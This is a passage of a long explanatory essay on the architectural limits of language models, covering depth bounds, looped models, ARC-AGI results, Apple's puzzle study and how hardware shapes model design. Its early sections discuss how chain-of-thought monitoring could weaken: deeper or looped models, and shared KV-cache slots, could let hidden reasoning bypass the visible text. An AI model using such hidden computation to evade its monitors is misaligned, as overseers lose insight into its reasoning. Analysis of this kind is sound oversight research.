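GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra. If the bound is right, depth at most doubled over that period, while fivefold annual growth would have multiplied training computation by about 280. The 22% annual growth that Sheffield and colleagues project would also give a factor of two, so Astra could have reached this depth without any unusual change of design.

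However, the increase in depth since GPT-4 may be recent. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, an increase that would take about three and a half to five and a half years at the projected rate.

According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with the model) shows that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. They say the cause is unclear but that greater depth may be a major contributor. Pachocki had said that monitorability was getting worse for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Both could be right, since a model can have more hidden steps and also write less informative text.

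### An adjustable number of loops

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood paper, welcomed OpenAI's openness about depth but objected that Pachocki's statement describes only the current depth setting. If Astra is a looped model, OpenAI might be able to run it with many more loops after little or no further training, and competitive pressure could lead the company to do so. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI can increase Astra's depth in this way, whether Astra can do an unusual amount in a single pass, and whether its design makes it natural to increase depth greatly in later models.

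*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that looping gives no extra reason for concern at equal depth. A 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once, and may be slightly easier, because the repeated layers share their weights. Its concern about looping is that developers could scale loops much more easily than layers. Extra layers make all of training slower and more expensive, whereas a developer could train a looped model mostly with few loops and add more at the end. It remains uncertain whether this works with hundreds of loops in a large model.

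Greenblatt's worry is about the strong form of the hardware claim, which is that future systems will keep today's limits. If a developer can freely change the number of loops, the limit on depth depends on how much extra loops cost, and cheaper hardware makes adding them more attractive.

### How low a bound has to be

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving doubts that a bound of this size offers much protection. He consulted specialists in circuit complexity, and so far they agree that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post interprets this as hundreds of layers, since existing models already have far more than a hundred serial operations.

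The theory of log-depth transformers supports Irving, because 80 layers are enough for more than 250,000 shuffles in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. But that result only shows that suitable weights exist, and GPT-5.5 without a chain of thought manages only tasks that take a person about three minutes. So a depth bound may be too loose to rule out much in theory, while trained models fall well short of it.

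Other researchers have proposed much higher thresholds. Fabien Roger counts a model as reasoning mainly in text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. He puts one pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations, so his threshold would allow 250 loops. The formula from Sheffield and colleagues gives about 8,000 for GPT-3, with its 96 layers, lists of 12,288 numbers and texts of 2,048 tokens. By that count, the same threshold would allow only 12 loops, so a rule based on a number of operations has to specify how to count them.

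It is also not known how depth translates into risk. The post cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors on one benchmark. That is a much weaker effect than for the time horizon, which doubled with a 1.3-fold increase in depth. Both estimates come from ordinary layers, and repeating the same weights may add less.

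### Shared memory between loops

Baert (2026) points out in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* that a low number of loops per token might not limit depth at all. For each token it writes, a transformer stores in a KV cache the numbers that attention will need later. A looped model would normally need a separate slot in the cache for each loop, but Huginn can reuse slots to save memory.

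Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots, so the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. When the model processes the next token, its first loop reads that slot and receives the result of the previous token's sixth loop. The result has passed from a later loop to an earlier one without going through text. Each further token can add about five loops to this hidden chain. Although no token gets more than ten loops, a text of 1,000 tokens allows a chain of about 5,000, even if the visible text is only filler.

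Here, a computational limit on memory leads to a design that removes an architectural limit. Pachocki's statement does not indicate whether Astra shares slots, or whether his figure covers one token or a whole answer. A commenter on Baert's post says that if OpenAI did share the cache this way, its public statements would come close to lying.

Baert also tested what Astra can do without writing any reasoning. Each prompt listed a long series of small calculations on four variables, such as "b = b - d", and asked for the final value of one variable. Measured by the number of steps at which a model succeeded half the time, Astra scored about four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as high as GPT-4. Astra could partly guess some of the answers using statistical shortcuts, so Baert built two stricter versions, one with only swaps and one with addition, subtraction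 and a bitwise operation. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

Baert concludes that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to what a model can do without a chain of thought. The test is one person's unreviewed work, and its results could be explained without shared slots or a hidden jump in depth. In *Ceiling of a Task*, each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of shuffles a model could track, so a doubling of depth might account for a threefold or fourfold lead. Better training on this kind of calculation could have the same effect. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without knowing how many loops Astra runs, if any, and whether a later loop can write where an earlier one reads.

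## Announced architectural limits and what became of them

When a language model fails at something people find easy, critics often blame its design and predict that bigger models will fail too. Several of these predictions are now old enough to check. Few came with a calculated bound like the one for the A5 shuffles, so critics were usually guessing at the cause.

### ARC-AGI and the claim about novelty

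François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark in 2019 to test whether AI systems can handle unfamiliar problems. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per task. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although simple brute-force searches had reached up to 50% years earlier.

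ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains these low scores by describing a language model as a store of small programs. The model fetches and runs the program that matches the prompt, but it can't combine programs into a new one for an unfamiliar task. On this account, making the model larger only adds programs to the store.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI benchmark. A second run used 172 times as much computation and scored 87.5%, and the cost per task rose from $26 to $4,560. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, concluded that "architecture is everything" and that more computation would not have brought GPT-4 to the same level.

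"Architecture" here includes how a system uses its model. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 worked, and suggested that it searched through possible chains of thought. OpenAI attributed o3 to more reinforcement learning, a change in training. It had also trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. Neither account shows that the network's layers had changed. The known differences are in the training and the number of forward passes per answer.

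The original claim held up only for language models run without any reasoning or adaptation at test time. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), models run this way still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with multi-step rules that take a person about 300 seconds. ARC Prize had warned that o3 might score below 30% on it. The public version of o3, which differed from the one tested in December, scored 3.0% in May 2025. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 95.0% for Astra and between 89.2% and 92.5% for four other models.

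These scores show that current models can do the tasks, but not that they can adapt to new ones, because the benchmark may have leaked into their training. ARC Prize found a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of plain numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the benchmark uses for those numbers.

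Even if the hidden test tasks never leak, a developer can have a model invent millions of similar tasks, check its answers automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked. The hidden tasks are then no longer unfamiliar to the model. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation believes this happened with leading models, whether or not developers intended it.

### One model and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score for each level is a human baseline number of actions divided by the player's number, squared, so a model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. The best model at launch scored 0.50% overall. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet as saying at the time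 that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The Foundation initially refused to count results from specially built harnesses. In its own trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke. On another game, the model scored 0.0% either way. The Foundation concluded that such harnesses contain their builders' knowledge of particular games, and that the models could perceive the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception, not planning, determines performance on the benchmark.

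OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest messages too. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

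OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, which summarises them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison itself. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while its Provider Adapter harness preserves hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for both on a set of games that the public can't see:

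| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

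At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. The score passed 62.7% without a new model or a larger budget, so that limit came from the system around the model, not from the network's architecture or a shortage of computation.

Some of the progress came from the model rather than the harness, however. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. OpenAI has confirmed only a bound on Astra's depth, so outsiders can't tell how much of that gain came from training, size or a new architecture.

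Before launch, ARC Prize predicted that even an AI system that could solve the games would need many more actions than a person. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a step change but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and leave out much of the real world's complexity.

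### Apple's puzzle experiments

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a sudden collapse in the accuracy of reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested the models on puzzles because they suspected that mathematics benchmarks had leaked into training data. Puzzles can also be made harder step by step without changing the rules.

One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. The other three puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens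 per attempt. A simulator checked every move.

Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as their reasoning versions, or better, on small puzzles. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted the results as a fundamental limitation of current reasoning models.

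The bound on fixed-depth circuits gives no reason to expect failure on the Tower of Hanoi, because the next move is easy to compute from the current position and a chain of thought can record each position. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) attributes the failure to the experiment.

The reply's clearest point is that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat holds three. The experiment included such cases and counted every answer as a failure, so the collapse in those cases was a fault in the test. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the use of unsolvable configurations.

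Lawsen's argument about output length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk one about 82,000, so the 64,000-token limit rules out only towers of 13 or more disks. Most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, where the list of moves would take about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early, quoting one model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early explains some failures, but not the invalid moves in other attempts.

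Small errors could also produce a sudden collapse. Suppose a model makes one uncorrected mistake per thousand tokens. It would write out a correct solution for five disks 73% of the time, for eight disks 8% of the time and for ten disks almost never, because larger towers take more steps, even though it is equally reliable at each one. A lower error rate or a habit of checking would move the collapse to larger towers. Such errors don't explain the decline in reasoning effort, which remains the most puzzling part of Apple's results.

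Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out, because a computer would have to run the program.

### Arithmetic and reversed facts

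Zhang's *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) treats the gap between knowing a method and carrying it out as an architectural limit, and cites Lawsen's programs as evidence. In one of Zhang's examples, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, but correctly explained how to compare decimals when asked.

Zhang proposes that attention, one of the two parts of a transformer layer, can pick out the numbers and the operation but can't produce a new value. The other part, the feed-forward network, has to do that. It processes each token separately, and Zhang argues that it can only approximate exact operations by matching patterns. He predicts that the problem will persist at any scale without a new architecture, and regards chain of thought and tools as ways around it.

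The claim is too broad. A circuit of fixed depth can compare two decimals digit by digit, so the known bounds on a forward pass don't rule it out. Zhang also acknowledges that his theoretical analysis covers only networks with one type of cutoff function. The wrong answers about 9.11 don't establish that the design prevents a model from answering correctly.

*Faith and Fate*, an earlier paper on the same theme by Nouha Dziri and colleagues (2023), reported that GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. Dziri's team argued that transformers match fragments of calculations from their training data instead of learning the general procedure, and that errors accumulate as problems grow.

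In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a model much smaller than GPT-4, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any intermediate steps. They began with examples that showed every step and gradually removed the steps during training. Standard training of the same architecture failed beyond four digits, so the training had caused the failure. The result doesn't refute all of the claim in *Faith and Fate*, because success on nine digits doesn't show that the model learned a procedure that works for any length.

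In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described another failure, the reversal curse, in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but when given the parent and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. The models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the problem was in how they had stored facts during training.

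Olga Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced the reversal curse in 2024 by also training models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact. Zhang lists the curse among the effects of architectural constraints, though he attributes it to uneven exposure in training. Reversing the text changes that exposure without changing the architecture.

OpenAI's launch results for Astra cover neither long multiplication nor reversed facts, so they don't show how much of either weakness remains.

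### The case for new architectures

People who think transformers have important limits can fairly object that these cases are a biased sample. Researchers look for tasks that current models narrowly fail, and replace them once models succeed, as ARC Prize has done twice, so well-known failures tend to be just beyond what models can already do. Later success on these tasks is weak evidence about harder tasks that nobody has made into a benchmark, and it doesn't affect the proofs about a single forward pass.

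The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2022 that scaling up language models won't lead to AGI and that the field needs new architectures. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes the OpenAI chief executive's bet that a future architecture will improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, an earlier recurrent design. Marcus presents this as a concession, but a better design may exist even if transformers have no hard limit. Marcus's claim about scaling is also hard to test because people disagree about what would count as AGI.

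Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the alternative proposed by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. His approach, JEPA, predicts a compressed summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. LeCun wants to combine it with systems that act and learn from the consequences. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had not seen before.

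Current systems are poor at learning from little experience. The article's author learned to drive in about 50 hours, whereas the model in Waymo's cars has driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. But V-JEPA 2 itself consists of transformer layers, so much of LeCun's objection concerns what a model learns to predict and whether it keeps learning. A developer could change both without abandoning the transformer. LeCun also has a commercial stake in this approach, which his startup AMI Labs is developing. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

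Companies that sell rival designs make the boldest claims. The chief executive of Pathway, which is developing an architecture called Dragon Hatchling, wrote *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs* for TechRadar. The article cites a test in which o3-mini-high, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 all scored 0% on a set of hard Sudokus. Sapient Intelligence, which ran the test, also develops an alternative architecture.

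According to the article, a transformer commits to each token it produces and can't keep several possibilities open or reconsider a dead end without putting each thought into words. Writing out dead ends adds work, but the model can still go back and try another digit. The scores come from models of early 2025. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to 95.0%, so a score of zero from that period is poor evidence about later models.

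The article also argues that writing a program to solve a Sudoku is "not the same as reasoning". Whether success with tools counts against a sceptic depends on the original claim. A program that runs outside the network doesn't refute a claim that the network can't do something unaided. GPT-5.5's three-minute time horizon without a chain of thought is a limit on the unaided network. Success with tools does count against a claim that AI systems won't be able to do the work, because developers sell systems that include the tools.

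TechRadar's article makes a better point about problems in medicine and law, where nobody can state the rules precisely enough to program them. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests this, because players have to discover the rules. Astra scored 99.9% in a harness that didn't let it run code, so it could discover the rules and plan without doing so. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a navigation program, then added programs for combat and predicting patrols. But the games behave the same way every time and have a definite end, unlike most medical and legal cases.

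## How hardware shapes which architectures are built

Developers choose among the designs they can afford to train and run, and the chips on sale largely determine which designs those are. When the chips change, developers often change their designs too. This is the main objection to the strong form of the hardware claim, that AI systems on future chips will have today's architectural limits, because that claim assumes the designs will stay the same.

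### The hardware lottery

The title of *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) refers to cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods, including backpropagation, by 1989, but the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising.

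Hooker blames much of the delay on CPUs, which are general-purpose processors. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and CPUs spent too much time moving data to and from memory. GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics and video games, could do many simple multiplications at once, and researchers began to use them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

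The obstacle in this case was computational, because a CPU could compute the same functions, though slowly. But people who saw only the poor results could easily blame the design.

Hooker predicts that progress will become more uneven as chips become more specialised. By her figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and pays off only if its use lasts more than three years. Manufacturers therefore build for models that already have customers. She cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, which ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

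*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, and suggests that chips optimised for them could hold back text diffusion models. Google has since built a text diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, so the chips haven't prevented their development. *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* (Schilling, 2026) describes a more restrictive chip, made by the company Etched, which has the transformer architecture built directly into the silicon. Anyone who buys such a chip has a strong financial reason to keep using transformers.

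Researchers can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which would also give manufacturers a market for those chips.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a year before Hooker's essay, that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. He explained that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan their projects as if the amount available were fixed. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off.

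Sutton's examples include chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where the same happened about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn from images replaced methods that looked for hand-chosen features such as edges. He expects search and learning to keep outperforming methods built on human knowledge because they can use almost any amount of computation.

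Sutton's bitter lesson is little help in predicting which learning method will win, because recurrent networks and transformers both learn from data and improve with more computation. Sutton treats computation as one quantity with a falling price, whereas Hooker argues that it matters which operations become cheap. GPUs made independent multiplications much cheaper, but had far less effect on the cost of operations that must run in sequence.

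Both essays give reasons to doubt that today's designs will last, but neither implies that the designs that replace them will have fewer architectural limits. One limit got worse when transformers replaced recurrent networks.

### Why parallel chips favoured transformers

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues point out in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) that a recurrent network needs about n successive steps to process a text of n tokens, while a transformer's attention needs a constant number. During training the whole text is already available, so a transformer can process every position at once.

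If a model stores each weight in two bytes, the chip fetches the weight from memory and does one multiplication and one addition with it per token, or one operation per byte. According to *The economics of speculative decoding*, a B200, one of Nvidia's AI chips, must do about 281 operations per byte to stay fully busy.

| Tokens processed together | Operations per byte | Share of the chip's top speed |
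|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 16 | 5.7% |
| 128 | 128 | 46% |
| 281 or more | 281 or more | 100% |

A recurrent network training on a single text of 4,096 tokens processes one token at a time, so the chip is idle more than 99% of the time. A transformer processes all 4,096 tokens together. If both have the same number of weights, the recurrent network takes about 281 times as long, ignoring attention operations and assuming the weights don't fit in the chip's own fast memory.

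A developer can use the chip fully by training the recurrent network on 281 texts in parallel. But each text still takes 4,096 steps in a row, and using a thousand chips fully would take 281,000 texts at once. Beyond some point, adding texts to a batch barely speeds up learning.

The effect is smaller in measurements of real programs. *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, timed six AI programs on two successive Nvidia chips, the V100 and the A100. For a recurrent speech recogniser, the share of running time when neither the arithmetic units nor the memory was busy rose from 5% to 29%. For BERT, an early transformer, it rose from 3% to 9%. Even so, the newer chip sped up the recurrent program 2.2 times and BERT 2.1 times, so the recurrent program didn't fall behind over this one generation.

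Parallel chips therefore gave developers a reason to adopt the transformer, which has little serial depth and an architectural limit that the older recurrent networks didn't have. A recurrent network can track the A5 shuffles at any length, but one forward pass of a transformer almost certainly can't.

### Memory traffic and number formats

A transformer loses much of its parallel advantage when it generates one token at a time. Serving many users at once makes up for this, because the chip can use each weight it fetches for several users' tokens. This doesn't help with the KV cache, which is different for each user's text. *The economics of speculative decoding* estimates that when a model like Llama 3 generates text, attention does about eight operations per byte fetched, under 3% of what a B200 needs to stay fully busy. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) likewise identifies memory bandwidth,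 the rate at which a chip can move data to and from memory, as the limit on such work, and adds that limited memory capacity can also leave a chip idle.

Developers therefore have a reason to choose layers that read less memory for each token:

- In multi-query attention, the parallel copies of attention within a layer, called heads, share one set of stored entries. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 2019 test on translation in which this cut the time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds and left quality almost unchanged.
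- In sparse attention, each token looks at only some of the earlier ones. One version looks at about √n of them, or a thousand in a text of a million tokens.
- In linear attention, a running summary of fixed size replaces the growing cache. The cost per token stops rising with the length of the text, but the fixed-size summary brings back the limit on copying that Jelassi's team proved for state-space models.

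Hybrids keep full attention in a few layers and use linear attention in the rest. Suppose a model has 60 layers and stores 4,096 bytes per token in each. With a text of 131,072 tokens, the model must read about 32 gigabytes from its cache for every token it writes. If 45 layers switch to linear attention, that falls to about 8 gigabytes, plus the small summaries those layers keep.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, saved memory and arithmetic in several ways, including a compressed cache, a mixture-of-experts design and lower precision in parts of training. Sanderson and colleagues report that its training took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed about as well or worse. The two models also differed in their data and other methods, so the elevenfold gap doesn't measure the effect of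 the design alone.

Smaller number formats also cut memory traffic, but they save much less time if the chip doesn't support them. The H100 has no native support for 4-bit numbers. An executive at ElastixAI, which offers competing hardware, told All About Circuits that operators who used them on an H100 got only 10% of the potential gain.

Faster low-precision arithmetic also makes memory a tighter constraint. If a chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones but has the same memory bandwidth, it needs to do about 562 operations for each byte it reads from memory to stay busy. A cache that still uses 16-bit numbers leaves the chip idle even more of the time, so shrinking the cache helps more.

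Hardware also affects which kind of sparsity developers use. Many networks contain zeros scattered among their weights, and a chip could save work by skipping them. A Stanford group writing on Human Progress says CPUs and GPUs don't exploit these zeros well. The group's own chip used, on average, one-seventieth of a CPU's energy. Mixture-of-experts models skip whole blocks of weights, which leaves the large multiplications that GPUs do well. This fits Hooker's account, though these models may also have succeeded for other reasons.

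Better software or chips can ease memory bottlenecks without changing the model. FlashAttention computes ordinary attention in pieces that fit into a GPU's fast memory. It cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger model from 484 to 320 minutes. *RPU* (2026) proposes a chip built around memory bandwidth. In simulations of Llama 3 405B, it reports up to 45.3 times lower latency than an H100 system with the same power limit. If chips like this became common, developers would have less reason to replace full attention.

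### Dividing progress between computation and design

Several studies have tried to measure how much progress came from better methods rather than more computation. They use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a new method reduces the training computation needed to match an old one. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho analysed hundreds of language models and estimated a 22,000-fold total gain from 2012 to 2023.

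In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this figure with experiments. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its improvements with older methods, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most individual improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from an LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7.

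They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million weights. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformers to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If this trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, switching to transformers reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by about 2.6, for a combined factor of roughly 3,360.

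These results make it hard to separate the contributions of computation and design, because the value of a design depends on the amount of computation. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods might have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to ten years of Moore's law. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers seem to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but they have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

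The experiments also bear on the hardware lottery. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, so chip idle time didn't affect the results. The transformer still performed better, which suggests that its success wasn't only due to how well it fits GPUs. But its advantage was small at small scales, and without cheap parallel computation developers might never have reached the scales where it became large.

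The figure of 352 is uncertain because it comes from extrapolating a trend in tiny models to budgets of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. Researchers have also put much less effort into tuning LSTMs for large scales than into tuning transformers. The tests used a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012, so the result doesn't show how modern recurrent designs would compare.

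Other researchers disagree about the total. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the 2024 study may have overestimated progress about tenfold, because better methods and larger budgets tended to arrive together. That correction would give about 2,200, close to Gundlach and colleagues' total. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, and found faster progress in methods than earlier work had. Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that progress in pretraining comes mostly from data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test.

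Sanderson and colleagues classify methods by whether their benefits depend on scale. They estimate from published results that the transformer gives a 20- to 50-fold gain in training efficiency, and they count it as compute-dependent. They also trained small GPT-2-style models of two sizes for 50,000 steps each. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change to the model | Gain with 50 million weights | Gain with 110 million weights |
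|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, a way of marking word order | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the first three rows are compute-independent and the last two compute-dependent, but the numbers are only weak evidence for this. The combined gain in the third row fell by almost half in the larger model, so it seems to depend on scale. The larger model with sparse attention also had a lower error than the unmodified one, which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's definition.

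The two teams draw different conclusions about restrictions on hardware. Sanderson and colleagues expect better methods to keep improving models even if computation stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on computation could slow progress in methods substantially, partly because researchers may not be able to tell from small experiments which new methods would work well at scale.

None of these experiments varied the type of chip, so they can't show how much hardware influenced the choice of design. The historical evidence is only a correlation over a few generations of chips and models, during which data, software and budgets also changed. A controlled comparison would need to test equally well-tuned recurrent networks and transformers at several sizes, on both parallel chips and chips built for fast serial work. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would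 have succeeded on different hardware.

### Better chip designs on older manufacturing

Chips also have architectures, and a better one can make up for older manufacturing. *Defying Moore* examines this by comparing chips from different manufacturing generations, which the industry labels in nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer processes with smaller transistors.

The study first estimates how much a chip would gain from newer manufacturing alone, using the same reasoning as Amdahl's law. Suppose a language model runs for 100 hours on a 12nm chip, with 64 hours limited by arithmetic, 26 by memory bandwidth and 10 by delays. Moving the chip to 3nm makes arithmetic about 14.5 times as fast, so the 64 hours shrink to 4.4. If the delays are divided by the square root of the increase in transistor density, the 10 hours become 3.9. The 26 hours stay the same, because memory bandwidth doesn't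 depend on transistor size. The total falls to about 34 hours, so three generations of manufacturing make the model run only 2.9 times as fast.

The study then models Galileo, a 12nm design that leaves out GPU parts that AI programs don't need and sends data directly to the units that will use it. One version does 2.5 times as much work per second as Nvidia's 7nm A100 when running models and 2.2 times as much when training them. A larger version outperforms the 5nm H100 by factors of 1.4 and 1.1.

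Nobody has built Galileo, and these averages cover many kinds of programs. BERT, the program most similar in structure to a large language model, trained faster on the H100. According to the study, this was because of the H100's 8-bit number format, which a 12nm chip could also adopt. BERT's architectural limits would be the same on both chips.

### Models designed for unusual chips

Some companies start with a new kind of chip and design a model to fit it. Extropic is developing chips that use the random electrical fluctuations in transistors to sample from probability distributions (Extropic, 2026). In July 2026 the company signed a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million to help take the chips from prototype to production.

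Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) introduces models for its Z1 chip, which consists of pbits, circuits that fluctuate randomly between 0 and 1. Each pbit has adjustable connections to only 16 others, so an ordinary transformer layer, which connects every input number to every output, doesn't fit the chip. In Z1T, each output takes only four inputs, the weights have four bits, and a local operation replaces standard attention. A conventional chip next to the Z1 handles the operations that the Z1 can't.

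Extropic claims more than 100 times the energy efficiency of a GPU, but calls the work an initial study. MindStudio, a company blog, says that the conventional chip uses over 95% of the energy in the test system. If so, even a Z1 that used no energy would save less than 5% of that system's total. MindStudio also says that Extropic doesn't expect production hardware before 2027. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports that an earlier project by Extropic and MIT, which also relied on simulations, claimed a gain of up to 10,000 times.

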